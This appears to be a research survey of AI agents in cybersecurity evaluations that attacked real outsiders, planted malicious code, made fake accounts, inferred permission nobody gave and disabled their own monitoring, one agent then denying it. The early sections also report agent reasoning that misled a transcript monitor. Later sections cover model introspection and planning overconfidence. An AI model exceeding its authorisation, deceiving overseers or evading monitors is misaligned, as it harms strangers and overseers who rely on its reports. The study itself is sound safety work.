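Anthropic changed its explanation of these incidents. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the three incidents the company then knew of as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed motivated reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty set-up. In September, Anthropic withdrew the original claim, writing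 that it should not have made such strong statements about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Much still supports the July explanation that the models mistakenly believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic had given them false information, and practice networks often include realistic details. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, so a model that guesses "simulation" when in doubt will usually have been right. Mythos 5 gave up its original route when a tool output made clear that the host was real. It also never tried to hide its actions, as a model that knew it was attacking strangers might have done. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise attributes the problem to the companies that supply the tests rather than to four separate failures by models.

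The other explanation is that Mythos 5 was reckless, and that believing in a simulation was convenient because it allowed the task to continue. This fits the replays in which the model changed what it said about the target but not what it did. It also fits the model's failure to test its surroundings systematically, even while it was looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which would be unusual in an exercise. The model also acknowledged possible harm in only 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Measurements of the model's internal activity weakly supported this explanation, although it is difficult to establish whether a model's reports reflect its internal states.

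Independent evidence comes from a July incident with Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst of them, it tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. It called the people involved "personas". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers said in August that they weren't yet sure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

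In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted that run from a summary of the work so far, with simulated tools. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it simply resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16.

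A lack of information doesn't easily explain this. The model could draw the right conclusion from the summary when asked, but didn't use it when it acted. Five of the six other models in the comparison also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said real people would be harmed. But the result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight or absent in the others.

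Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 17%, it argued that the maintainer couldn't be an outsider because a proper exercise would never allow an attack on one. This assumes the attack was part of the exercise, which was the point in question. Mythos 5 produced more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

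All the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that let the task continue, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as a sign of motivated reasoning. Some of this imbalance would probably have appeared without motivated reasoning, because the maintainer was real and bad arguments tend to favour false conclusions. The attacks that continued despite 16 clarifications are stronger evidence of motivated reasoning.

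Both explanations can be true, in different proportions for different models. A mistaken belief explains much of what the research model did, since changing the belief reliably changed its behaviour. It explains less of what Mythos 5 did. The difference matters because better information would correct a mistaken belief, but a model driven to finish its task may find reasons to dismiss that information.

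This kind of reasoning can also mislead systems that monitor an agent. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the September analysis. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half. The reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that the targets were simulated.

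METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. AISI is also sharing its own transcripts with METR. METR didn't appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is separate and more limited, and is based only on a report Anthropic wrote in August.

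### Lower rates in newer models

Anthropic and AISI built simulated exercises to see how common the behaviour is. In Anthropic's version, the agent could succeed only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. AISI ran 100 scenarios and recorded, among other things, whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

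| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 is far worse than the other Claude models in both tests. The absolute rates are much less informative, because Anthropic counted more kinds of harm and its automated auditor tried to provoke them. The problem extends beyond Claude, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of AISI's runs. It also correctly stated in 89% of them that its tool results were fabricated.

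In Anthropic's test, the Claude models took severely harmful actions only after saying that the environment or the people in it were fake. They were right in this case, so the result can't show whether the belief caused the harmful actions or was an excuse for them. The newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and they were less likely to take severely harmful actions when they did reach that conclusion.

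Järviniemi and colleagues warn that the newer models may have behaved well because they suspected they were being tested for alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of AISI's runs, while later Claude models mentioned it far more often. The newer models' lower rates could therefore reflect better judgement of their situation rather than greater restraint.

Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but it did find that one of its decisions probably made the problem worse. While training Mythos 5, it dropped some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, because it feared they made the model lazy. The released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, while a version trained from the same midpoint with more of these exercises averaged 2.8. Anthropic now considers dropping them a mistake.

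### Knowing where one is but not what one may do

When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.7 during the attack whether the target company was real, it said yes in 89% of its answers. It also said in 75% that it had authorisation to access the company's system. It reasoned that the system must belong to the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the system from the exercise's network. In replays, its reasoning included doubts about whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time.

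Anthropic could therefore test the two beliefs separately. In unmodified replays, Opus 4.7 took some action against the real site about 69% of the time. Adding a domain record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed the rate (67%), as one would expect if the model already knew the company was real. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read from the site and changed nothing. A direct message from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero.

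The model could also work out the right answer when questioned. In one exchange it put the probability that it was authorised at 95%, reasoning that taking part in the exercise was the authorisation. The researchers then asked who exactly had granted it, and whether it extended to a real company's live system. That single question led the model to concede, in every such exchange, that it had no permission. During the 2,000 or so actions of the real run, nobody had asked Opus 4.7 this question, and it had treated access as permission.

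The early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption under different pressure. It had accidentally cut off its own target, recognised that the task was now impossible, and tried to quit. A fault in the harness made the command fail, and it tried to quit seven more times before looking for other machines. Its reasoning never described the environment as simulated or addressed whether the new direction was authorised. Only 1% of its reasoning considered that the machines might belong to somebody unconnected with the exercise. An agent that could quit might have done no harm, as the research model's replays also suggest.

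In response, Anthropic now advises testers to state in every prompt which targets and actions are in scope, and to phrase limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if the model finds a working connection. If the prompt instead says "You do not have internet access," a model that finds a connection learns only that the statement was wrong, or concludes that the connection must be fake.

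Instructions don't always work either. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples. Limits usually appear in the prompt, where they may be more effective than in a summary. But an agent on a long job often works from summaries, and its owner can't assume that a prohibition will be as effective there as in the prompt.

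Agents also exceed their permissions outside hacking exercises. Researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University reported in October 2026 that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. A rate like this depends heavily on how often the tasks give an agent a reason to overstep, so it can't be applied directly to everyday work.

That same month, OpenAI described two cases from its own operations, covered by ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them later denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might only have been too persistent, but it had no explanation it found satisfying. Like Opus 4.7, these agents inferred permission that nobody had given them. A control that relies on the agent's own account of its permissions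 would fail in such cases, so the harness needs its own record of what the agent may do.

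## Whether language models can observe their own internal states

Anthropic withdrew its first account of what its models had believed during the hacking exercises because that account relied on what the models said. The same problem arises when an agent says "I am unsure about this script", because the words would be the same whether or not an internal state had caused them.

### Four criteria for introspection

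In the Anthropic study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) counts a model's description of its own state as introspection only if the description meets four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | A description that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model says it added two numbers by carrying the one, but its internal calculation worked differently |
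| Grounding | The state causes the description, so a different state would have led to a different description | A model correctly calls itself a transformer because its training taught it the phrase |
| Internality | The cause runs inside the model, not through text it has already written | A model works out that a user has tricked it by rereading its own strange replies |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers a fact about its state before putting it into words | Researchers stimulate a model to say "love", and it completes the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word |

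In the "love" example, the description is true, and an internal state caused it. But the model never registered that it had a thought about love. It only had an urge to say the word, which fit the sentence it had begun. Lindsey therefore asks models whether they notice an unexpected thought. An urge to say "love" doesn't by itself produce the answer "yes", so that answer requires a further step that responds to the urge. This evidence is indirect, and Lindsey didn't try to find the representation itself.

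### Concept injection

As a language model reads and writes, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Concept injection changes these numbers without editing the text. For the concept "bread", it works as follows.

1. The researcher asks the model to tell them about bread and records the activations at one layer just before the reply. Subtracting the average activations for other words leaves a vector v that stands for bread.
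2. In a new conversation, the researcher explains that they can inject "thoughts" into the model's network, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. While the model reads the question and replies, the researcher adds the vector to the activations h at that layer, so that they become h + αv. The number α sets the strength.
4. The researcher repeats the conversation without an injection to count false alarms.
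5. Another model grades the replies. A reply succeeds if it is coherent, claims to detect a thought, names the right concept, and makes the claim before mentioning the word.

The fifth step enforces internality, which means the model must detect the injection without relying on its own output. A model that writes about bread for two sentences and then remarks on it could have detected the injection from those sentences.

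With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, so their true false-alarm rate is unlikely to be above about 3%. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Its detection rate was still 18% when the prompt invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it wasn't claiming to detect a thought just to have an excuse to mention the concept.

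Most trials failed. After an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections overwhelmed it. When "vegetables" was injected, it remarked that fruit and vegetables are healthy. The model also did much worse without being told about injections. Asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it gave replies that suggested introspection in 2 of 50 trials. An agent running a database migration is in much the same position, because it has no instruction to look for a disturbance.

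### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B detected 54% of injections but named the right concept in only 14% of trials, while Llama 3.1 405B detected 32% and named the right concept in 13%. Neither model gave a false alarm, though one had only 30 control trials and the other 50.

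The wrong guesses show that the models had little information about what had been added. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". That was also Llama's most frequent wrong guess, and the rest tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. A model with partial access to an injected "bread" might have guessed "toast" or "flour".

Lederman and Mahowald then stopped the injection just before the model began its reply. Qwen still detected about as many injections, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. So the right answers seem to have come partly from the injection pushing the word out during the reply, as in the "love" example, while detection did not depend on that push.

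Some of the detections are probably not real either. At one setting where Qwen detected many injections, it also said in 29% of replies that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that it does detect something. But its detection rate minus its rate of saying yes to absurd questions measures that ability better than the detection rate alone.

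### Reports that need only the input

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in a strong sense must meet two conditions. One is privileged access, which means the report must depend on internal information that nobody could recover from the input text. The other is second-order computation, which means the report must come from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess".

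Privileged access is stricter than Lindsey's internality, which excludes only what a model could infer from its own output. The second condition exists because everything a model does depends on its activations. A model uses its activations even to label a film review as positive, which nobody calls introspection. Singh and colleagues also imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow unusually large. Its reports would be accurate and have an internal cause, but the rule wouldn't be monitoring anything in the sense they mean.

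They first applied the condition of privileged access to an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. The experimenters gave the model short descriptions of behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that one loves her. They computed a score from the model's activations for each description and used the scores to sort the descriptions into two groups. They then showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. It did well, apparently by accessing its own activations.

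In one version, however, the score largely tracked whether the behaviour was wrong, which anyone can tell from the text. When Singh and colleagues removed that link by deriving the score from shuffled moral labels, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common group. In another version, the score followed the direction in which the activations varied most. A simple classifier that saw only the words, before any layer of the model had processed them, did at least as well as the model on that version.

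A second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, asked models to report how strongly they held each of two conflicting beliefs, for example that the capital of France is Paris and that it is Rome. Gemma-3-27B picked the correct level out of three 48% of the time for the true belief and 42% for the false one. A classifier given only the names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 57% and 50%. The names alone therefore carry enough information to match the model's performance, perhaps because models hold firmer beliefs about things that appear often in their training data. The comparison doesn't show that the classifier is better at the task, because it learned from hundreds of examples and the model from 30.

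### A prompt that imitates an injection

Concept injection meets the condition of privileged access, because the text is the same with and without the injection. But in Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are either both true or both false, so a model that can detect only that its state is unusual will seem to detect that someone altered its activations.

Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials in which only the prompt changed. In this "gaslight" condition, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a topic such as sushi and that everything it said must relate to that topic. This may make the model's state unusual, but the researchers don't edit its activations directly. In some versions the model could answer only "injection" or "nothing", while in others it could also answer that the researcher had manipulated the prompt.

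| Model and choice of answers | Claimed an injection when nothing had changed | When there was an injection | When only the prompt had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, two answers | 0% | 11% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two answers | 20% | 36% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, three answers | 12% | 40% | 17% |

Gemma claimed an injection more than four times as often after the strange prompt as after a real injection. With only two answers available, that mistake is understandable, since the experimenter had put the idea there and the model had no way to say how. The third answer lets the model name the prompt as the source, so this explanation no longer applies. With that option, Llama-3.1-70B claimed an injection more often when there was one, but it attributed 38% of the real injections to the prompt, almost as many as it identified correctly.

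The model also answered "nothing" in 55% of the trials where the prompt had changed, even though recognising a manipulated prompt requires only reading, not introspection. It may have had trouble with the task itself, so its failure is weak evidence that it can't introspect. Singh and colleagues conclude only that passing the original test doesn't show that a model can introspect. They couldn't run their version on the Claude models in Lindsey's study, because only Anthropic can alter those models' activations.

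### Inside the models that detect injections

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how a model gets from an injection to a report, working mainly on Gemma-3-27B. Late in the network, a set of "gate" features (patterns of activity that researchers can isolate) pushes the model towards answering "no". Earlier in the network, hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" each respond weakly to some kind of disturbance and turn the gates down. When the researchers set the leading gates back to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. This makes it unlikely that injections merely tilt the model towards "yes".

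A model's ability to detect injections into its internal states depends on how developers train it after it has learned to predict text. Before that stage, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability appeared when developers began training the model on pairs of better and worse replies. Training it only to imitate good replies didn't produce the ability.

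Training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues suppressed Gemma's tendency to refuse requests, detection rose from 11% to 64%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. Adding a trained vector to the model's activations raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms. Models often learn to deny having thoughts, so an agent's report that it notices nothing inside itself may be no more informative than a report that it notices something.

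*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could locate a change in their own activations, which is harder than detecting one. The researchers altered the activations at one of ten marked words, or at none, and the model had to give the word's label or answer "none". Guessing among the ten would be right 10% of the time. With concepts chosen because they had worked well in earlier trials, three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters averaged between 44% and 66%. The researchers scored only the first token of each answer, so the models could not use earlier parts of their own reply as a clue.

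Here too, one group of components controlled whether the model reported a change. One or two others, which Zou and colleagues call router heads, mostly determined the location it gave. The researchers copied the first group's output from a trial with an injection at one word, and the router heads' output from a trial with an injection at another. The models named the word from the router heads' trial in 38% to 40% of cases and the word from the first group's trial in 3% to 5%.

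Zou and colleagues reply to the critics that a model can be both detecting an anomaly and introspecting. They argue that detecting a change counts as introspection if the change is internal and causes the report in the right way. The dispute is partly about what "introspection" means, since both sides accept that some models respond to changes in their activations. For safety, it matters more whether models can detect the states people want to ask about, such as a belief or a doubt, as well as artificial disturbances.

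A model's ability to detect an injected change may not show that it can observe its ordinary internal states. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's activations on one of nine sentences, using an injection four times the size of a typical activation. Early in training, the model's own answers were no better than chance, but a simple classifier reading its activations located the sentence 98% of the time. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the classifier was right 37% of the time, against about 11% for guessing. The finished model located the sentence in 90% of trials, but an injection this large leaves a trace that is very easy to read, so the result is little evidence that the model could notice something as faint as its own doubt about a script.

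### Training models to report their states

If models don't introspect reliably, developers could try to train them to. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report how active a particular neuron, one of the many numbers a layer computes, had been at a particular word. This report is simple enough to check exactly.

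Ordinary training on correct answers seemed to work, as the reports correlated strongly with the neuron's true values on new text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value with a random one as the model read the text, the reports stopped matching in most positions. For neurons in late layers, they were usually no better than chance. The models had learned to estimate the neuron's usual activity from other signals that go along with it, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. In Lindsey's terms, the reports were accurate but not grounded.

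Their remedy was to alter the neuron during training as well, and to reward the model for reporting the altered value. The training minimises

w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on altered values) + β × (drift from the original model),

where w and β set the balance. The new reports followed the altered values much better and stayed accurate on natural ones. The advantage on natural values was largest for text unlike the training data, such as Bengali, where the old cues presumably worked less well.

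These findings have severe limits, though. A model trained to report some neurons couldn't report others, or the same kind of signal in layers it hadn't been trained on. The main experiments used models with 1 and 2 billion parameters. Reporting a single number is also closer to taking a measurement than to reflection, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge when they say their method doesn't meet Lindsey's fourth criterion.

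Models can also learn to report accurately without being trained to report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional customers. One customer, Gregor Samsa, was buying a washing machine, and the researchers had randomly set the weights he gave to noise and price. The model saw only examples of choices, never the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it to state those weights. Early in training, its choices already matched the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its stated weights hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

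The researchers then measured which parts of a model mattered for choosing and which for reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the similarity averaged 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that didn't. Deciding and reporting therefore seem to share a cause in the accurate models, as grounding requires, and this evidence doesn't depend on what the reports say. But the model may have stored the fact that Gregor hates noise and retrieved it for both tasks, without observing any decision as it was made. Smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, chose well, but the weights they stated tended to run opposite to the ones they used.

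### Knowing one's limits without introspection

An agent can learn its limits without observing anything inside itself. If its owner keeps a log of 200 past migrations, the agent or anyone else can learn from the log that the agent usually fails when the backup is encrypted. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found that models' knowledge of their own accuracy is largely of this kind. They trained Llama3-70B to predict which exam questions it would answer correctly, and trained Qwen2.5-72B to predict the same about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. If Llama had useful private information about its own knowledge, its predictions should have been more accurate than Qwen's.

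A small model trained on the past answers of eight models predicted their mistakes better than copies that were each trained on the answers of only one. For Gemma3-27B, the AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.87. Llama may still have some access to its own states, since two predictors can reach the same score in different ways, but any such access gave it no advantage on these questions.

An agent can also report its internal state accurately and still be wrong about what it can do. Suppose the migration agent is confident about its backup, observes that internal state, and correctly reports, "I am confident that I can restore this." The report could meet all four of Lindsey's criteria, and the restore would still fail because the agent's account can't read the encryption key, which introspection could not have revealed.

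Suppose a model outputs "I am unsure" at the right times, but only because hard questions look hard. On a test of 100 questions, it correctly answers 45 of the 50 that look easy and 15 of the 50 that look hard. If it forecasts a 90% chance of being right on each easy-looking question and 30% on each hard-looking one, its calibration on the test is perfect and its AUROC is 0.81.

A model that uses only the question to predict whether it will answer correctly isn't introspecting. Another model could make the same predictions by reading the same questions, so they don't require privileged access to the first model's internal states. The predictions also aren't grounded in those states. If researchers weakened the model's memory of an answer without changing the question, it would state the same confidence.

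Real models seem to respond to cues like these. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave models math contest problems and reworded each one several times. When a model's answers to a problem varied more across the rewordings, more of the other models tended to fail that problem. This held even among problems the model had solved in their original wording, with average correlations of 0.42 and 0.55 on two sets. Some of those solutions were probably lucky, so part of the inconsistency may reflect the model's own uncertainty. The rest reflects how hard the problem is for models in general. Confidence can also follow cues unrelated to difficulty. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when it comes from the user,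 largely regardless of whether the answer is right.

If a model predicts its accuracy from how hard questions look, its forecasts are good enough for its owner as long as the questions that look hard are the ones it tends to get wrong. Suppose an update damages the model's memory of one database, so that it now gets only 40% of the easy-looking questions about it right. The questions look the same as before, so the model still forecasts 90%. A model that could observe how weakly it recalled each answer might notice at once. The owner could catch the problem from a track record only a little more slowly. After 20 questions, the owner would expect about 18 right answers and see about 8.

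An owner deciding which jobs to give an agent can usually rely on its record of results instead of its introspection, as long as new jobs resemble old ones and someone checks the results. That record helps much less in explaining why an agent attacked a stranger's computer, because an agent that thought the target was simulated and one that didn't care whether it was real could leave the same log. Investigators who want to use the agent's own explanation first need evidence that the agent would have explained itself differently if it had believed something else.

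## Why strong planning can make poor self-knowledge more costly

An owner with a long record of an agent's results can often manage without the agent's self-knowledge. Such records are thinnest for long, unusual jobs, which are the jobs owners most want to give to agents that plan well. The argument that strong planning makes poor self-knowledge more costly has four premises:

1. Planners choose their actions partly by their own forecasts of success.
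2. The more plans an agent compares, the more it tends to overestimate the one it picks.
3. A longer plan commits more before a failure shows.
4. People check an agent less when it looks competent.

If all four hold, the same misjudgement does more damage when a strong planner makes it. The argument applies to agents that try to do what their owners want, since overconfidence may hinder an agent with hostile aims.

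### Whether forecasts steer choices

When Barkan and colleagues offered models paid contracts, the models' choices followed their inflated forecasts. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested the link more directly by changing a model's confidence. They gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and an option to abstain. From earlier trials, they had extracted the difference between the model's activations when it was more and less confident. Adding this difference to the activations made the model abstain less often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The questions hadn't changed, so the confidence signal must have affected the choice.

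The best evidence against the premise comes from *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Models received one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. A model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure when the penalty is 10, and at least 99% sure when it is 100. The models answered almost everything at every penalty. On a set of very hard exam questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% at penalties of 10 or more and still rarely abstained. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. When Wang and colleagues applied the threshold in code instead, GPT-5-mini's average loss, scaled to the penalty, fell from 0.54 to 0.09.

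These results are compatible if confidence affects a model's choices but the size of a possible loss barely does. Kumaran and colleagues also told models what level of confidence to require, and the models adjusted to it. The models Wang and colleagues tested had to work out that level from the penalty, and apparently didn't. The contracts in Barkan and colleagues' experiment always had a dollar at stake, so the experiment couldn't show whether models neglect the size of a loss. An agent that ignores the stakes would delete the old customer tables as readily as a scratch file, and better forecasts alone wouldn't stop it.

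All of these experiments involved a choice between acting and declining. An agent that chooses among several plans may just follow the procedure it saw most often in training, without comparing forecasts. The more it does this, the less its forecasts and the number of plans it could have compared matter.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an agent compares plans and picks the one with the highest forecast. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that options chosen this way turn out worse than forecast on average, even if the individual estimates are too high no more often than too low. This happens because the option with the highest forecast tends to be one whose estimate was too high.

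Let every plan have a true success chance of 0.6, and let each forecast equal 0.6 plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation σ of 0.1. The expected overestimate of the chosen plan is

σ × m(N),

where m(N) is the average value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

| Plans compared | Average forecast for the chosen plan | Overestimate | Chance that the best forecast exceeds 0.7 |
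|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.25 | Almost 100% |

The harm comes from using the winning forecast to decide whether to act at all. The choice of plan doesn't matter here, because all the plans are equally good. If the job is worth attempting only when its chance of success is above 0.7, the agent should decline it. But it goes ahead by mistake 16% of the time when it considers one plan, and 82% when it considers ten.

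The same effect appears in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review reporting that groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four earned part of the predicted profit. The closest example from AI is best-of-n sampling, in which a program generates n answers and keeps the one an imperfect scoring model rates highest. As n grows, the chosen answer's score keeps rising, but its true quality peaks and then falls. This is worse than in the table, where the true chance of success stays at 0.6.

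Searching through more plans usually helps when some are better than others. Suppose that the true chances of success vary around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the forecast errors are as before. The best-looking of ten plans then has an average forecast of 0.82 and an average true chance of 0.71. That plan is better than a random pick, but the agent still overestimates its chance of success by 0.11. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) includes a table showing that the overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move apart. When three options have the same true value, the expected overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations. When their true values are two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21, and the best option has the highest estimate 92% of the time.

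Correlated errors also weaken the curse. If every pair of forecasts has errors with correlation ρ, the overestimate is

σ × √(1 − ρ) × m(N).

An agent's errors are probably correlated, because one mistaken belief about itself can affect every plan it considers. With a correlation of 0.75, the overestimate for ten plans falls from 0.15 to 0.08. But the shared part of the error remains. If the agent overrates all its plans by 0.2, comparing more of them won't change that 0.2.

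The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to pull each estimate towards the average before using it. In its simplest form,

corrected forecast = average + w × (forecast − average), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the plans' true chances. When all plans are equally good, τ and w are zero, and every forecast becomes 0.6. When τ and σ are both 0.1, w is one half, and the winner's forecast of 0.82 becomes 0.71, which is correct on average. The agent or its owner needs past results to estimate the average and the spread. An agent that pulls its forecasts towards an average that is itself too high will stay overconfident.

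Shrinking forecasts in this way is a form of recalibration. If an agent's forecasts are calibrated for each plan and the plans are independent, choosing the plan with the highest forecast creates no bias. But the calibration has to hold for the plans the search turns up. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate and calibrated on past data, yet the option it picks delivers none of the predicted gain, because the search led to options with very little data. An agent looking for a way to save disk space may likewise settle on an unusual combination of tools, where its forecasts are least reliable.

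Unfamiliar plans have an advantage when an agent compares plans by their forecasts, because those forecasts vary more. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 for the five familiar plans and 0.2 for the five unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar plan will have the highest forecast about nine times in ten.

### Forty steps at 97%

An agent can also misjudge a long plan by being slightly wrong about each step. Suppose the migration agent believes that it gets each step right 99% of the time, while the true figure is 97%. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the job, its believed and true chances of success over 40 steps are

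0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67% and 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 30%.

An error of two percentage points in the agent's estimated chance of success on a single step has become an error of 37 points for the whole job. Over five steps, the error would be only 9 points. It peaks at about 54 steps and then shrinks, because even the overconfident agent expects to fail at a long enough job.

Real agents repair many of their errors. If the migration agent notices and fixes two thirds of them, only 1% of steps leave lasting damage, and its chance of success rises to 67%. The accuracy of its own estimate then depends on how well it knows its ability to catch mistakes. If it thinks it fixes 90% of its errors but actually fixes half, it expects to succeed 89% of the time and succeeds 55% of the time.

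Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose that in 80% of runs the agent understands the old database and gets 1% of steps wrong, while in the other 20% it misunderstands the database and gets 11% wrong. The average error rate is still 3% per step, but the agent completes 54% of its jobs instead of 30%, because most of the errors fall in runs that would have failed anyway. METR's results for GPT-5 also suggest clustering, since the agent either always succeeded or always failed on about two thirds of tasks of similar length. The simple calculation therefore probably makes long jobs look harder than they are.

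A job's length matters less than how long an error stays hidden and what the agent does in the meantime. In the migration, no later step used the backup, so the agent's error about it stayed hidden until the old tables were gone. A 200-step job with a reliable test every five steps may well be safer than a ten-step job with a deletion in the middle. But strong planners get more of the long jobs, and working longer doesn't reliably make an agent less confident. The Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested grew more confident as they worked, even on tasks they went on to fail.

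### What makes people check less

People could make up for an agent's poor self-knowledge by checking its work. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants saw a question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, but the explanations didn't convey that confidence to participants.

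Longer explanations made participants more confident without making them better at spotting errors. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure", people's judgements improved. The models tested are now old, and most participants knew little about the subjects, so the exact figures may not apply to an engineer watching a modern agent.

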